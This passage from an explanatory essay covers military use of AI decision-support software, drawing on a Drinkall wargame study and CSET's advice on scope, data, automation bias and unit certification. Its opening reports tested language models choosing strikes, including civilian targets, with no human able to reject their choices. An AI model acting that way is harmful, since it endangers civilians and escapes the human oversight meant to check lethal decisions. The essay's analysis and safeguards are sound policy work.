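A SHAP chart for a single strike might show that a report of enemy movements mattered most, but not that another model would have chosen fewer civilian targets or that the same model would have been more restrained a few turns earlier. Those comparisons need repeated trials, and they bear directly on which model to buy and how long to let it run. The percentages are weak evidence about systems in use now, because newer models have replaced all three that Drinkall tested, the tested versions had no military adaptation,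 and they made decisions with no human to reject their choices.

### Conditions for using the software

CSET gives commanders practical advice that doesn't depend on seeing inside the model, and groups the main questions under scope, data and human-machine interaction. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sets out much of the reasoning behind this advice.

Scope means the tasks and conditions for which someone has shown that the software works. Probasco and colleagues warn that a program trained to find flooded buildings in images of Houston may fail in Germany, where the landscape looks different. Similarly, convoy software tested on paved European roads might do badly in a desert. The problem is worse for a language model sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy", because an officer who gets good advice on routes may start asking it about ambushes.

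The software can use physical laws and past measurements to estimate how much rain will slow a truck, but an enemy's decision to attack depends on people whom nobody can fully observe. Probasco and colleagues compare the remaining uncertainty to a coin toss. Thousands of tosses can show that a coin is fair, but not how the next toss will land. An explanation can make a prediction about the enemy sound better founded without making it more certain.

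CSET advises commanders to ask whether the data supports the conclusion. Combat data is scarce, and sensor placement can skew it. If drones watch only the southern road, the software will receive more reports of trouble there and may recommend the northern road because nobody has looked at it. A chart of how the model used the retrieved reports would be accurate but would not show that the northern road went unwatched.

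The advice on human-machine interaction treats the officer and the software as one system, whose weaknesses include automation bias and the habits of the organisation. CSET notes that a headquarters may rely on software because it seems easy to use, especially in extreme situations, when commanders will accept more risk. A test for the convoy should therefore measure both the routes the software recommends and the routes officers choose with it under realistic time pressure.

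CSET makes five recommendations. Commanders should set the times, places and circumstances in which their units may use a system. Operators should train on its limits, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an exam. Units should renew their certification regularly and share performance figures with data scientists and testers. Each unit should have a responsible-AI officer who documents the system's flaws and users' mistakes.

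The five measures would cost more than adding a chart to the screen, and CSET bases its case for them on known weaknesses of AI and of people, not on trials. The last measure would help produce some of the missing evidence. If units recorded whether the officer on each convoy followed or overrode the software, along with the weather and the outcome, testers could eventually give later officers a success rate for rainy mornings.
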